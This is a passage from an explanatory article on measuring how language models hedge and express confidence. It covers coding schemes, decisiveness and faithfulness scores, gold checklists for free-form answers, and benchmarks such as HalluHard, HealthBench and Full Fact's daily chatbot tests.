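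General disclaimers are a bigger problem. If every reply ends with "I can make mistakes, so please check important information", a word count may classify every reply as hedged, although the disclaimer gives no information about any particular answer. It is better to record disclaimers separately and code only the words attached to the answer.

Human coders can see what a hedge applies to. Sadi and colleagues used a three-level code: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" and all plain statements) and assertive ("definitely"). One label per reply is still crude. For example, "Canberra is the capital, and Parliament probably moved there in 1927" states the capital plainly but hedges the date, so coders need a rule for which one counts.

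A third method scores decisiveness, which is how certain a claim sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1. A language model splits the reply into claims and scores each one, guided by what people usually take such phrases to mean. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* uses a scale that includes these phrases:

| Phrase | Decisiveness |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0.20–0.30 |
| Possible | 0.40–0.55 |
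| Likely | 0.55–0.70 |
| Very likely | 0.80–0.90 |
| Certain | 0.90–1.00 |

Scoring claims separately solves the problem of side remarks, but a closing disclaimer is still ambiguous because the judge may ignore it or lower the score of every claim. Scores at the bottom of the scale are also hard to interpret, because calling an answer "unlikely" denies it more than it hedges it. One model in the paper, asked who directed *Two of Us*, replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley and named nobody else, which is closer to an abstention than to a hedged answer. The paper's accuracy measure only checks whether the gold answer appears somewhere in the reply, so it would count "It is unlikely that Woody Allen directed it" as right if the gold answer were Woody Allen.

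Language models seem to score decisiveness much as people do. The same paper reports a rank correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5 and human labels on 100 replies, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and human ratings of short texts. But a judge that scored every reply 0.1 too high would still correlate perfectly with human ratings, so evaluators should also report the average difference between model and human scores.

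Readers also disagree about how much confidence the same phrase conveys. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore describes perceived confidence with a beta distribution, which has a mean and a concentration. A single decisiveness score doesn't distinguish between two replies with a mean of 70%, even if readers agree more closely about one than the other. Readers' estimates typically differ from that mean by about 5 percentage points when the concentration is 100, and by about 14 when it is 10.

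### What a phrase means and what it predicts

Duan and colleagues compared what people understand by a phrase with how well the phrase predicts a right answer. They prompted GPT-4o to use phrases from a list when answering science questions from the SciQ dataset. They then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which answers were right. If a reply contained several phrases, they averaged the values, because research suggests that listeners do roughly the same.

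| Phrase | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

In these results "I think" is a better sign of a right answer than "very likely", but the individual values look unreliable. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" share exactly the same fitted value, and "likely" has exactly zero, so it may be that few answers contained each phrase. The prompt also supplied the hedges, and GPT-4o might use them differently without them in the prompt.

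The two sets of values suit different purposes. On GSM8k, the set of simple mathematics problems, the human values predicted GPT-4o's errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41, while fitted values reached about 0.6. A company could use fitted values internally to decide which answers to check. But an evaluator needs the human values to measure how confident a reply sounds to its reader. If answers marked "very likely" are usually wrong, the wording is misleading, and fitting a new value to the phrase would hide that.

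### Five models and 142 questions

Sadi and colleagues studied unprompted hedges in replies from gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any replies. Of the 142 questions, 78 were on general knowledge and 64 on specialist topics such as clinical medicine. Each model answered two versions of every question, one complete and one missing its key referent, which gave 1,420 replies. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty, though the request for concision may have discouraged some hedging.

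Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The table gives results for each version of the questions. The last row and the first figure in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Full question | Referent removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% | 44% |
| Hedge-when-wrong rate | 22.3% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Hedge-when-right rate | 8.2% | 16.4% | 11.1% |
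| Confident-wrong rate | 30% | 25% | 27% |

The models hedged more when they were wrong, but too rarely for hedging to be a strong signal of error (AUROC 0.56). The table somewhat overstates how often they were confidently wrong, because the code counts answers containing "likely" as unhedged.

The shortened questions are the more revealing test because they give the model an obvious reason to hedge. To answer "Of which tribe was this chief?", it has to guess which chief the user means. Yet hedging on wrong answers rose by only 5 points, which could be chance, while hedging on right answers doubled. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions included the referent the model had assumed or a note that something was missing.

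The share of wrong answers without a hedge also varied by model, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemma 4's lower share doesn't prove that it detects its errors better, because it may hedge more often on all answers. A comparison would also need to measure how often each model hedges when it is right.

Registering the hypotheses in advance helped less here than it might have, because the hypothesis about wording had no threshold. It predicted only that a model "still sounds sure of itself" when wrong, while two of the other hypotheses had thresholds of 15 and 10 points. Almost any low rate of hedging would have supported it, so the measured rates are more informative than whether the hypothesis was supported.

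Fourteen of the questions were also faulty because they referred to answer options that the models never saw. Models answered the full versions of these questions wrong 91.8% of the time, and these errors made up about a fifth of all wrong answers to full questions. The errors are little evidence of what the models know, but they are still relevant to confidence, because a careful model would have pointed out that the options were missing.

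### Two repairs to the labels

Two of the authors scored the replies, and both scored 600 of them. On the first pass, their kappa was only 0.498 for hedging, compared with 0.853 for correctness. They reread the registered definitions, scored the hedging again, and agreed on all 359 replies that both had scored for hedging. Perfect agreement about tone is unusual, and may mean that they settled on a nearly mechanical rule. It shows that two people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that ordinary readers would see the same replies as hedged.

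For the second repair, Sadi and colleagues relabelled 247 replies as abstentions, most of which the raters had scored as wrong answers. The team found them by reviewing 468 replies that contained clarification or refusal language, with help from an AI assistant. Of the 247, 238 were replies to shortened questions.

Without this correction, coverage on the shortened questions would have been almost 100% instead of 66%, and selective risk could have been as high as 68% instead of 52%. The correction also affects the hedging result, because a reply like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" sounds doubtful. If all 247 had stayed in the data as hedged wrong answers, the hedge-when-wrong rate would have been about 49%, twice the published figure, and many of the errors counted as hedged would have been sensible questions.

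Counting the labels would have exposed the mistake. The published totals imply that only four of the 1,420 replies were labeled as abstentions before the review, and all four were empty. Sadi and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of labels with the rubric's categories before any analysis, and a nearly empty abstention category is an obvious warning.

### Faithfulness and the cMFG score

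Sadi and colleagues also planned to ask each question repeatedly to see whether the answers stayed the same, but they didn't run that part. The repeated answers would have let them compare the models' wording with their internal uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) turned that comparison into a score. A reply's faithfulness, as in *MetaFaith*, is 1 minus the average gap between each claim's decisiveness (D) and the model's confidence in it (C). Researchers estimate C by sampling many replies to the same question and taking the share that don't contradict the claim.

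Suppose a model is asked which planet has the most known moons and answers Saturn in 12 of 20 samples and Jupiter in the other 8. Its confidence in Saturn is 0.6. An unhedged "Saturn" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6, while "It is likely Saturn" has a faithfulness close to 1.

Saturn is the right answer, but suppose another model learned about moons from articles written when Jupiter held the record, and it names Jupiter in all 20 samples. An unhedged "Jupiter" then has a faithfulness of 1, even though it is a confident error. "Possibly Jupiter" would be better for the reader, but its faithfulness would be only about 0.5.

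Across a whole test, too, a perfectly faithful model can assert wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70, every sample gives the same answer, so the model asserts it, and 55 of those answers are right. On the other 30, only half of the samples agree with its answer, so it says "possibly", and 12 of those are right. Its wording matches its confidence on every question, but it hedges 18 of its 33 errors and asserts the other 15, which gives it a confident-wrong rate of 15%.

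Averaging faithfulness over all the replies in a test would give too high a score to a consistent model that never hedges. Suppose a model asserts all 100 of its answers. Its confidence is about 0.95 in 82 of them, and the other 18 fall two in each lower tenth of the confidence scale. Its average faithfulness is 0.86. Yona and colleagues therefore introduced the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG), which groups replies into ten bands by confidence, averages faithfulness within each band, and weights the bands equally.

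For a model that asserts everything, faithfulness equals confidence, because 1 − (1 − C) = C. The ten band averages then run from about 0.05 to 0.95, so the cMFG is 0.5. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* reports only slightly higher scores for three open-weight models, 0.52 or 0.53 under an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

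The paper treats 0.5 as the cMFG score for any wording unrelated to confidence, including random hedging, but this holds only when the wording is extreme, with decisiveness (D) at 0 or 1. If a model puts "possibly" in front of every answer, so that D is always 0.5, the average gap across the bands is 0.25 and the cMFG is 0.75. If D varies at random between 0 and 1, the cMFG is about 0.67. Readers could not tell from either model's wording which answers to doubt. The paper's best result after fine-tuning a model to hedge is 0.79, only slightly above the 0.75 for uniform hedging. A report of cMFG should therefore also show whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

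Empty bands distort the score as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that cMFG gives each empty band a score of 0.5. A perfectly faithful model whose confidence is always above 0.6 has six empty bands, so it scores 0.7 instead of 1. The paper's revised score, cMFG\*, averages only over the range of confidence the model shows, and gives this model a 1. But a model with the same range that never hedges would score about 0.8 on cMFG\*, so the revised score needs a baseline for each model.

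### Accuracy for each hedge

An evaluator can also measure how often answers with a given hedge are right, without measuring the model's internal confidence. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) did this for a system that combines a model's own knowledge with facts retrieved from a knowledge graph. The model first writes notes on what it knows, and a small trained component labels each note with a confidence in words. The model then reads the notes and the retrieved facts, and states what is true "as far as I know". The table shows how often that statement was right.

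| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% of 626 | 70.9% of 1,025 |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% of 120 | 51.2% of 484 |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% of 99 | 30.0% of 237 |
| No hedge word | 58.7% of 1,758 | 61.1% of 712 |

Both models' accuracy falls as their wording becomes more doubtful, so the hedges are informative. But all three levels still sound too confident. In Duan and colleagues' table, people take "confident" to mean about 90% and "likely" about 66%, well above either model's accuracy. Plain statements are also right much less often than those marked as confident, so a missing hedge is not a reliable sign of certainty.

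A model can hedge mostly on wrong answers and still leave most of its errors unhedged. Qwen did this because it rarely hedged at all. If the second and third rows count as hedges, it hedged about 14% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. Llama hedged 41% of its wrong answers and 22% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.60.

These hedges weren't spontaneous either, because the notes already included a confidence level in words, which the models may partly have been copying. The test also reused each question with four versions of the retrieved facts, three of them altered, so the sample is less varied than the counts suggest. The results show that a model can pass on graded doubt when the system supplies it, but they are weaker evidence about how an ordinary chatbot hedges.

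### How readers respond

Pham and Tran note that counting the warnings in a system's output doesn't show whether people read or act on them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle. A person who can see the target pattern tells an AI which pieces to place. Only the AI can see the 24 available pieces, so an instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them.

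The researchers showed 210 people recorded turns in which GPT-4.1 had placed a piece, and asked whether they would accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right. Each person saw one of five versions:

| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
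| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew the right pieces, added them to 36 wrong placements, about half of the total. On those turns, people who saw the hedge with the description accepted the placement 34% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw only the description.

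A real system has no record of which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. They asked GPT-4.1 separately for a probability for each piece and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. The model didn't write these hedges itself. In tests on the same puzzle, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 each hedged on less than 1% of turns.

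Of the 42 hedges added this way, 29 (69%) were on wrong placements. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, since 64% of all placements were wrong. One reason may be that the models often assigned high probability to their wrong placements. When the researchers put more lookalike pieces on the board, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the stated probabilities hardly spread out. The models often shifted probability to a single lookalike, much as the invented model above settled on Jupiter.

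### The cost of a false hedge

Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong placements with a hedge, and from 87% to 49% on the 13 right ones. People had no way to tell a false hedge from a justified one, and both lowered the AI's apparent confidence from about 87 out of 100 to about 35.

Thirteen placements are a small sample, and Poelitz and colleagues present that result as descriptive only. The drop on wrong placements wasn't statistically significant either. As a rough estimate from these figures, if one person judged all 42 hedged placements, the hedges would prevent about five wrong acceptances and about five right ones. They would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong piece did more harm than rejecting a right one.

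A false hedge reduced acceptance of a right answer by 38 points, about 2.4 times the 16-point reduction that a justified hedge produced for a wrong answer. Nobody has shown that people react the same way to factual answers. If they do, the hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured, 64% of which were on wrong answers, would be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer did at least 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For a more accurate model whose hedged answers are wrong only 25% of the time, that ratio would have to be about 7. As models make fewer errors, their hedges therefore have to be better targeted to remain as useful.

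A needless hedge does less harm when the answer is easy to check. In the puzzle, people who didn't accept a placement could ask the AI to explain it, which might take only a few seconds. A patient who gets a needlessly hedged answer about a medicine may have to call a doctor, or may reject correct advice.

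## Free-form answers scored against gold checklists

A single label can't describe a free-form answer. A chatbot asked how Canberra became the capital of Australia will write a few paragraphs, in which most of the statements may be right and a few wrong. It may hedge one date and assert the next, and it will almost certainly leave something out. Labeling the answer "incorrect" puts an answer with one wrong date in the same class as one that is wrong throughout, and labeling it "hedged" doesn't show whether the hedged statement was one of the wrong ones.

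Evaluators label each claim separately. To decide whether a claim is right, they can use a gold checklist, which lists the facts a good answer should contain or must not contradict.

### Building and using the checklist

1. Write the checklist from reliable sources, before anyone has seen a model's answer, and note the source of each item.
2. Mark each item as essential or optional. An item is essential if an answer without it would mislead the reader or fail to answer the question.
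3. Split the model's answer into claims that each state one fact, and keep any hedge attached to its claim.
4. Compare each claim with the checklist. It may match an item, contradict one, or be off-list, which means that the checklist doesn't settle it.
5. Label each claim as asserted or hedged.
6. Mark the items that no claim covers as omitted.
7. Add up the labels over many answers and calculate the rates.

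Evaluators have to write the checklist before they read the answers, because the answers influence what they put on it. If every model leaves out the same fact, an evaluator who starts from the answers will probably leave it out too, and nobody will notice the omission.

Scoring needs a rule for claims that are vaguer than the checklist item. If the item gives the year as 1908, "Parliament chose the site in the early twentieth century" doesn't contradict it, but doesn't supply the year either. A model that is unsure of a date can avoid an error this way without using a hedge word. The simplest rule is that a claim matches only if it is as precise as the item, and that the item counts as omitted if the claim is vaguer.

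An answer can also admit a gap, as in "I don't know when Parliament moved". This abstention on one item deserves its own label, because the reader now knows what to look up and would probably not have noticed a silent omission.

### An answer with twelve claims

Suppose the evaluator has written a checklist of 12 items on how Canberra became the capital. The table compares it with an invented answer.

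| Item | Importance | Claim in the answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital | Essential | Same | Right, asserted |
| The constitution required a site in New South Wales | Essential | Same | Right, asserted |
| The site had to be at least 100 miles from Sydney | Essential | At least 50 miles | Wrong, asserted |
| Parliament met in Melbourne in the meantime | Essential | None | Omitted |
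| Parliament first chose Dalgety, in 1904 | Optional | None | Omitted |
| Parliament chose the Yass-Canberra district in 1908 | Essential | Same | Right, asserted |
| The federal government took over the territory in 1911 | Optional | "Possibly in 1915" | Wrong, hedged |
| Walter Burley Griffin won the competition to design the city | Essential | Same | Right, asserted |
| He won it in 1912 | Optional | "I think in 1912" | Right, hedged |
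| The city got its name in 1913 | Optional | Same | Right, asserted |
| Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927 | Essential | In 1937 | Wrong, asserted |
| The present Parliament House opened in 1988 | Optional | Same | Right, asserted |

The answer also claims that Griffin had worked for the architect Frank Lloyd Wright and that his wife, Marion Mahony Griffin, made the drawings for the competition entry. Neither claim is on the checklist, so the evaluator can check 10 of the answer's 12 claims against it.

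The usual rates now apply to claims instead of questions:

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong, out of checkable claims | 2/10 | 20% |
| Wrong, out of checkable claims | 3/10 | 30% |
| Hedge-when-wrong rate | 1/3 | 33% |
| Hedge-when-right rate | 1/7 | 14% |
| Recall (items the answer gets right) | 7/12 | 58% |
| Recall of essential items | 4/7 | 57% |

Both confident errors are on essential items, and the hedged error is on an optional one. A reader who checks only the hedged dates will correct 1915 to 1911 and still believe that Parliament moved in 1937.

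Three errors are far too few to judge a model's hedging, so an evaluator has to combine many answers, either by pooling their claims or by averaging their error rates. Suppose one answer has 40 claims with 2 confident errors and another has 4 claims with 2 confident errors. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 4/44, or 9%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 27.5%. The pooled rate describes a typical claim and the average describes a typical answer, so a report should state which it uses.

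### Claims that the checklist doesn't settle

The 20% figure excludes the two off-list claims. Both are true, so confident errors make up 2 of all 12 claims, or 17%. A judge that treated every claim missing from the checklist as an invention would count 4 confident errors out of 12, or 33%, which is twice the real rate.

The range widens quickly as answers get longer. With the same 10 checkable claims and 30 asserted off-list ones, the share of confident errors could be anywhere from 5% (2/40) to 80% (32/40). Long answers therefore need some check beyond the list. The evaluator can look up every off-list claim, or a random sample if there are too many. The evaluator can also add confirmed facts to the checklist, but must then rescore every model on the longer list so that all are measured against the same one.

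Chatbots often make claims that a short checklist doesn't cover. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, matched more than 22,000 synthetic questions, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?", to official answers from the government website gov.uk. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the chatbots rarely admitted they didn't know, and that their lengthy replies often went beyond the official information or buried the key facts. A scorer can use an official page to confirm the claims it contains, but not to refute every extra claim a chatbot might add. A checklist also gives full credit for a key fact in the eighth paragraph, where many readers won't reach it.

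### Why recall has to stand beside the error rate

The model in the example could have lowered its error rate by writing less. If it had kept only its six right assertions, its error rate would have been 0% and its recall would have fallen only from 58% to 50%. A model that wrote just the sentence about Sydney and Melbourne would also have an error rate of 0%, but its recall would be 8%.

An F-score combines the two measures, as it does on SimpleQA. For checklists, it equals twice the number of matches divided by the sum of checkable claims and checklist items. The full answer scores 14/22, or 0.64, the six-claim answer scores 12/18, or 0.67, and the single sentence scores 2/13, or 0.15. The F-score counts a hedged match as a full match and a hedged error as a full error, so the hedging rates still need to be reported with it.

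We can apply the theory section's scores for hedged answers to each claim in a free-form answer. A right assertion earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A hedged claim earns 0.5 if it is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong. An omission scores 0, like an abstention. The full answer then gets 6 − 6 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points, the same as a blank answer, and the six-claim answer gets 6.

It is tempting to subtract points for omissions as well, at least for essential items. But suppose an omission loses 1 point. Asserting a claim that has probability p of being right is then worthwhile when

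p − 3(1 − p) > −1

which means when p is above 50%. Without the penalty for omissions, the threshold was 75%. A model would gain by filling gaps with guesses, and the evaluator would have recreated the problem with ordinary accuracy in a milder form. Reporting recall as a separate figure is safer.

### Checking every claim against a body of text

Evaluators can avoid writing a checklist by looking up whatever the model claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised this approach with *FActScore*. They had models write biographies, split each biography into short "atomic" facts, and calculated the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. This approach reduces the off-list problem but doesn't remove it, because a true fact that is missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported. The score also measures only precision, so a model raises its score by leaving out claims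 it is unsure of.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google. In their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), a language model extracts the claims, runs several searches for each one and decides whether the results support it. They also added a form of recall. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer and N the number of unsupported ones, then

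precision = S/(S + N)

recall at K = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

and F1@K is 0 if S is 0. K is the number of supported facts that a reader would want, and the evaluator has to choose it.

The choice of K can change which answer scores higher. The full answer about Canberra has 9 supported claims (7 matches and the 2 true off-list claims) and 3 unsupported ones. With K = 12, it scores 0.75 and the six-claim answer scores 0.67. With K = 6, it scores 0.86 and the six-claim answer scores 1.

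F1@K also gives every relevant, supported fact the same credit. An answer could reach K with details about the design competition and never explain why Australia needed a new capital. A checklist would catch that omission because its author decided beforehand which facts a good answer needs. Since looking up every claim is still the better way to find made-up ones, an evaluator with the budget for both should use the checklist to measure recall and search to check the claims that aren't on it.

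### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that the earlier tests have become too easy. On LongFact, the question set published with SAFE, GPT-5 models can reach hallucination rates as low as about 1%, even without web access. They also object that SAFE uses only the snippets on a search results page. A snippet may leave out the table or footnote that supports a true claim, or may seem to confirm a false one.

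Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. The judge extracts claims, finds the cited sources, and reads the relevant parts of the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the model wrote.

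For programming, the judge looks at whole responses and counts any that install, import or call something that doesn't exist. The table shows the hallucination rates of two models with and without web search.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
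| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped both models greatly with research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases, and Claude's rate for programming was slightly higher with search. The averages combine percentages of claims with percentages of responses. Without programming, Claude's average falls from 71% to 31%.

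Most of the failures that remain involve real sources. On research questions, Claude's citations failed for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with search, while the content failed for 83.9% without search and 29.5% with search. Comparing these figures with the total rates shows that nearly every claim with a bad citation also failed on content. So among claims with a genuine source, about 74% went beyond it without search, and about 24% with search. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the same calculation gives about 66% without search and 49% with search. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

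These rates measure unsupported citations, so the share of false claims may be quite different. A true statement about a legal case fails if the model cites the wrong page, and a claim with several parts fails if the source doesn't support one part. In one of the benchmark's examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA has challenging questions on diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The whole claim counts as a hallucination because SimpleQA's answers are meant not to change over time. An evaluator who split the sentence into three claims would record one error out of three. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Claude with web search still produces incorrect information in nearly a third of cases, but the measure can't show that because it also counts true claims with faulty citations.

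HalluHard also can't show whether models hedge the right claims. Its claim-extraction prompt tells the model to skip hedging and expressions of uncertainty. If a hedged claim gets through anyway, the judging prompt treats uncertainty about a source's content as an abstention, which never counts as a hallucination. In the Canberra answer, dropping the two hedged claims would leave 8 checkable ones, 2 of them wrong, for an error rate of 25%. That rate is useful, but an evaluator would need the discarded hedges to calculate the hedge-when-wrong and hedge-when-right rates.

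Fan and colleagues don't measure recall either. They judge five randomly chosen claims from each response, and argue that this keeps long and short answers comparable. Sampling does stop the longest answers from dominating the average, but it can't detect omissions. The six-claim answer about Canberra would get a rate of 0% whichever five claims the judge drew.

The number of errors can also grow while the error rate stays about the same. On legal cases, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 46.2% of 1,184 sampled claims at low reasoning effort and 44.8% of 1,454 at high effort. Because the high-effort answers were longer and contained more claims, the same number of responses yielded about 650 failures among the sampled claims, compared with about 550 at low effort.

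The claims within a conversation aren't independent. Depending on the model, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn of research conversations reappeared later. The 1,500 claims that Fan and colleagues judge per subject come from only 100 conversations, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 1,500 independent claims. An evaluator can allow for this by calculating the margin from whole conversations instead of single claims.

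In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about artworks and research papers that the researchers had invented, but hallucinated more about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess but not enough to make it right. Questions about invented things, which make up a quarter of the Epistemic Honesty Quotient benchmark, may therefore overstate a model's restraint about real ones. Models also abstained much more on the short questions than in the long conversations, so a model that replies "I don't know" to a direct question may well assert the same doubtful fact in the middle of a paragraph.

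### Criteria written by doctors

Besides getting the facts right, a good reply to a medical question may need to ask for the patient's age or warn that the evidence is weak. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers these qualities with criteria that 262 doctors wrote for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

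One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. It divides conversations into three kinds, which gives a finer standard than counting hedges. When more information from the user would reduce the uncertainty, the model should ask a question. When the uncertainty would remain whatever the user added, the model should explain what nobody can be sure of. When there is no real uncertainty, it should just answer.

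A single total can hide the very difference that an evaluator of confidence is looking for. Suppose a parent asks how much of a fever medicine to give a child, and the criteria are:

- explains when to call a doctor (6 points)
- warns against giving another medicine with the same ingredient (5 points)
- asks how much the child weighs (4 points)
- gives a definite dose without knowing the weight (−5 points)

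A reply that explains when to call a doctor, gives the warning and states a definite dose gets 6 + 5 − 5 = 6 points out of 15, or 40%. A reply that only explains when to call a doctor also gets 40%. The total doesn't distinguish a reply containing a dangerous assertion from one that is merely unhelpful, so an evaluator should report the negative criteria separately, especially if a developer might use the total as a training reward.

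*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) is closer to a plain gold checklist. Fan and colleagues describe it as checking whether answers in a conversation contradict a gold answer and whether they contain the required facts.

### Fact-checkers and facts that change

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is the first report from a benchmark in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Over ten weeks, the charity's staff annotated replies by hand against their own benchmark answers. They found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were presenting outdated information as current and presenting rules from one part of the UK as applying everywhere.

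A carelessly written checklist can miss both faults. If a rule holds in England but not in Scotland, an answer that states it without that limit is true for readers in England and false for readers in Scotland. The checklist needs a separate item for where the rule applies, and an answer that omits the limit should not get credit for the whole rule.

The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings by TRT Haber. Checklist items also need dates. On 15 September, DeepSeek stated that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A grader using a gold answer from the start of the summer would have marked this as right.

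The same report explains how Gemini got a plausible but wrong number. On one day in August, it was asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, but not those on 1 August. When a model calculates a number itself, it should hedge it or at least show the calculation, so that a reader can find any mistake.

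Asking the same question every day can show that a chatbot's answer changes, which a single run can't. When Full Fact asked when England last won a major football tournament, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. A model that keeps changing its answer has reason to express doubt, but some of the changes may come from web search, since a chatbot that uses it can find different pages on different days.

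Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, argued that the real problem is the chatbots' tone, which is equally confident whether an answer is right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. This is an informed observation by people who read the replies, but it isn't a hedging rate. The benchmark groups communicating uncertainty under "transparency" with citing good sources, acknowledging limitations and separating fact from opinion, so a chatbot that cites sources but never hedges could get the same mark as one that hedges and cites nothing. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the full results, so other researchers may be able to label the hedges separately.

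Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces up to about 7,700 replies. These replies are good evidence about consistency, but 22 questions are a narrow sample of what people ask.

In an earlier trial, begun in February 2026, Full Fact tested chatbots on claims that its reporters were about to fact-check. The reporters asked a neutral question just before publishing each article and again afterwards. The first round is a hard test of restraint, because the chatbot can't copy the charity's verdict and may have little other evidence. In five months the reporters recorded 39 major errors, including several chatbots' assurances that an AI-generated picture was real, but an error rate can't be calculated without the number of questions. Some chatbots later corrected themselves, often citing Full Fact's article, so asking only after publication would have missed those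 errors.

### A researcher's own biography

Looking up claims that aren't on the checklist takes time, and some can't be settled from public sources. A person who already knows the truth can settle them at once. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the false statements himself. He knows that he finished his doctorate in 2008 and has never had photography as a hobby, so he could reject claims that an outside judge would have had to leave open.

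His ranking lists 33 models by number of false facts. Thirteen had none, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro had 4, Grok 4 had 9 and gpt-oss-20b had at least 10.

The ranking shows the omission problem. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, about eight times as long, and made the most. Monperrus didn't count the true facts, so the ranking doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini gave more correct facts about him than Gemini 3 Pro or just made fewer claims. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as correct but calls the lack of any biography a different kind of failure. Scoring the biographies against a checklist of, say, 20 facts about his career would have given every model a recall score as well as an error count.

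The test also has only one question about one person, so the fact that GPT-5.1 made two errors and GPT-5 made none is no evidence that the newer model is worse. Even with perfect knowledge of the truth, the error counts are uncertain. The text reports eight incorrect facts for GPT-4, while the ranking reports seven.

Monperrus then tried to automate the marking. He gave language models a list of the false facts he had found and asked which of them appeared in each biography. The best judge did well, but this method can only find errors that some model has already made. For example, models had wrongly dated his doctorate to 2007 and 2009. If a new model gave 2006, the judge would find no match on the list, but it would catch the error if it had a checklist with the true year. Gold checklists should therefore record true facts, and may include known falsehoods only as extra examples for the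 judge.

### Calibration claim by claim

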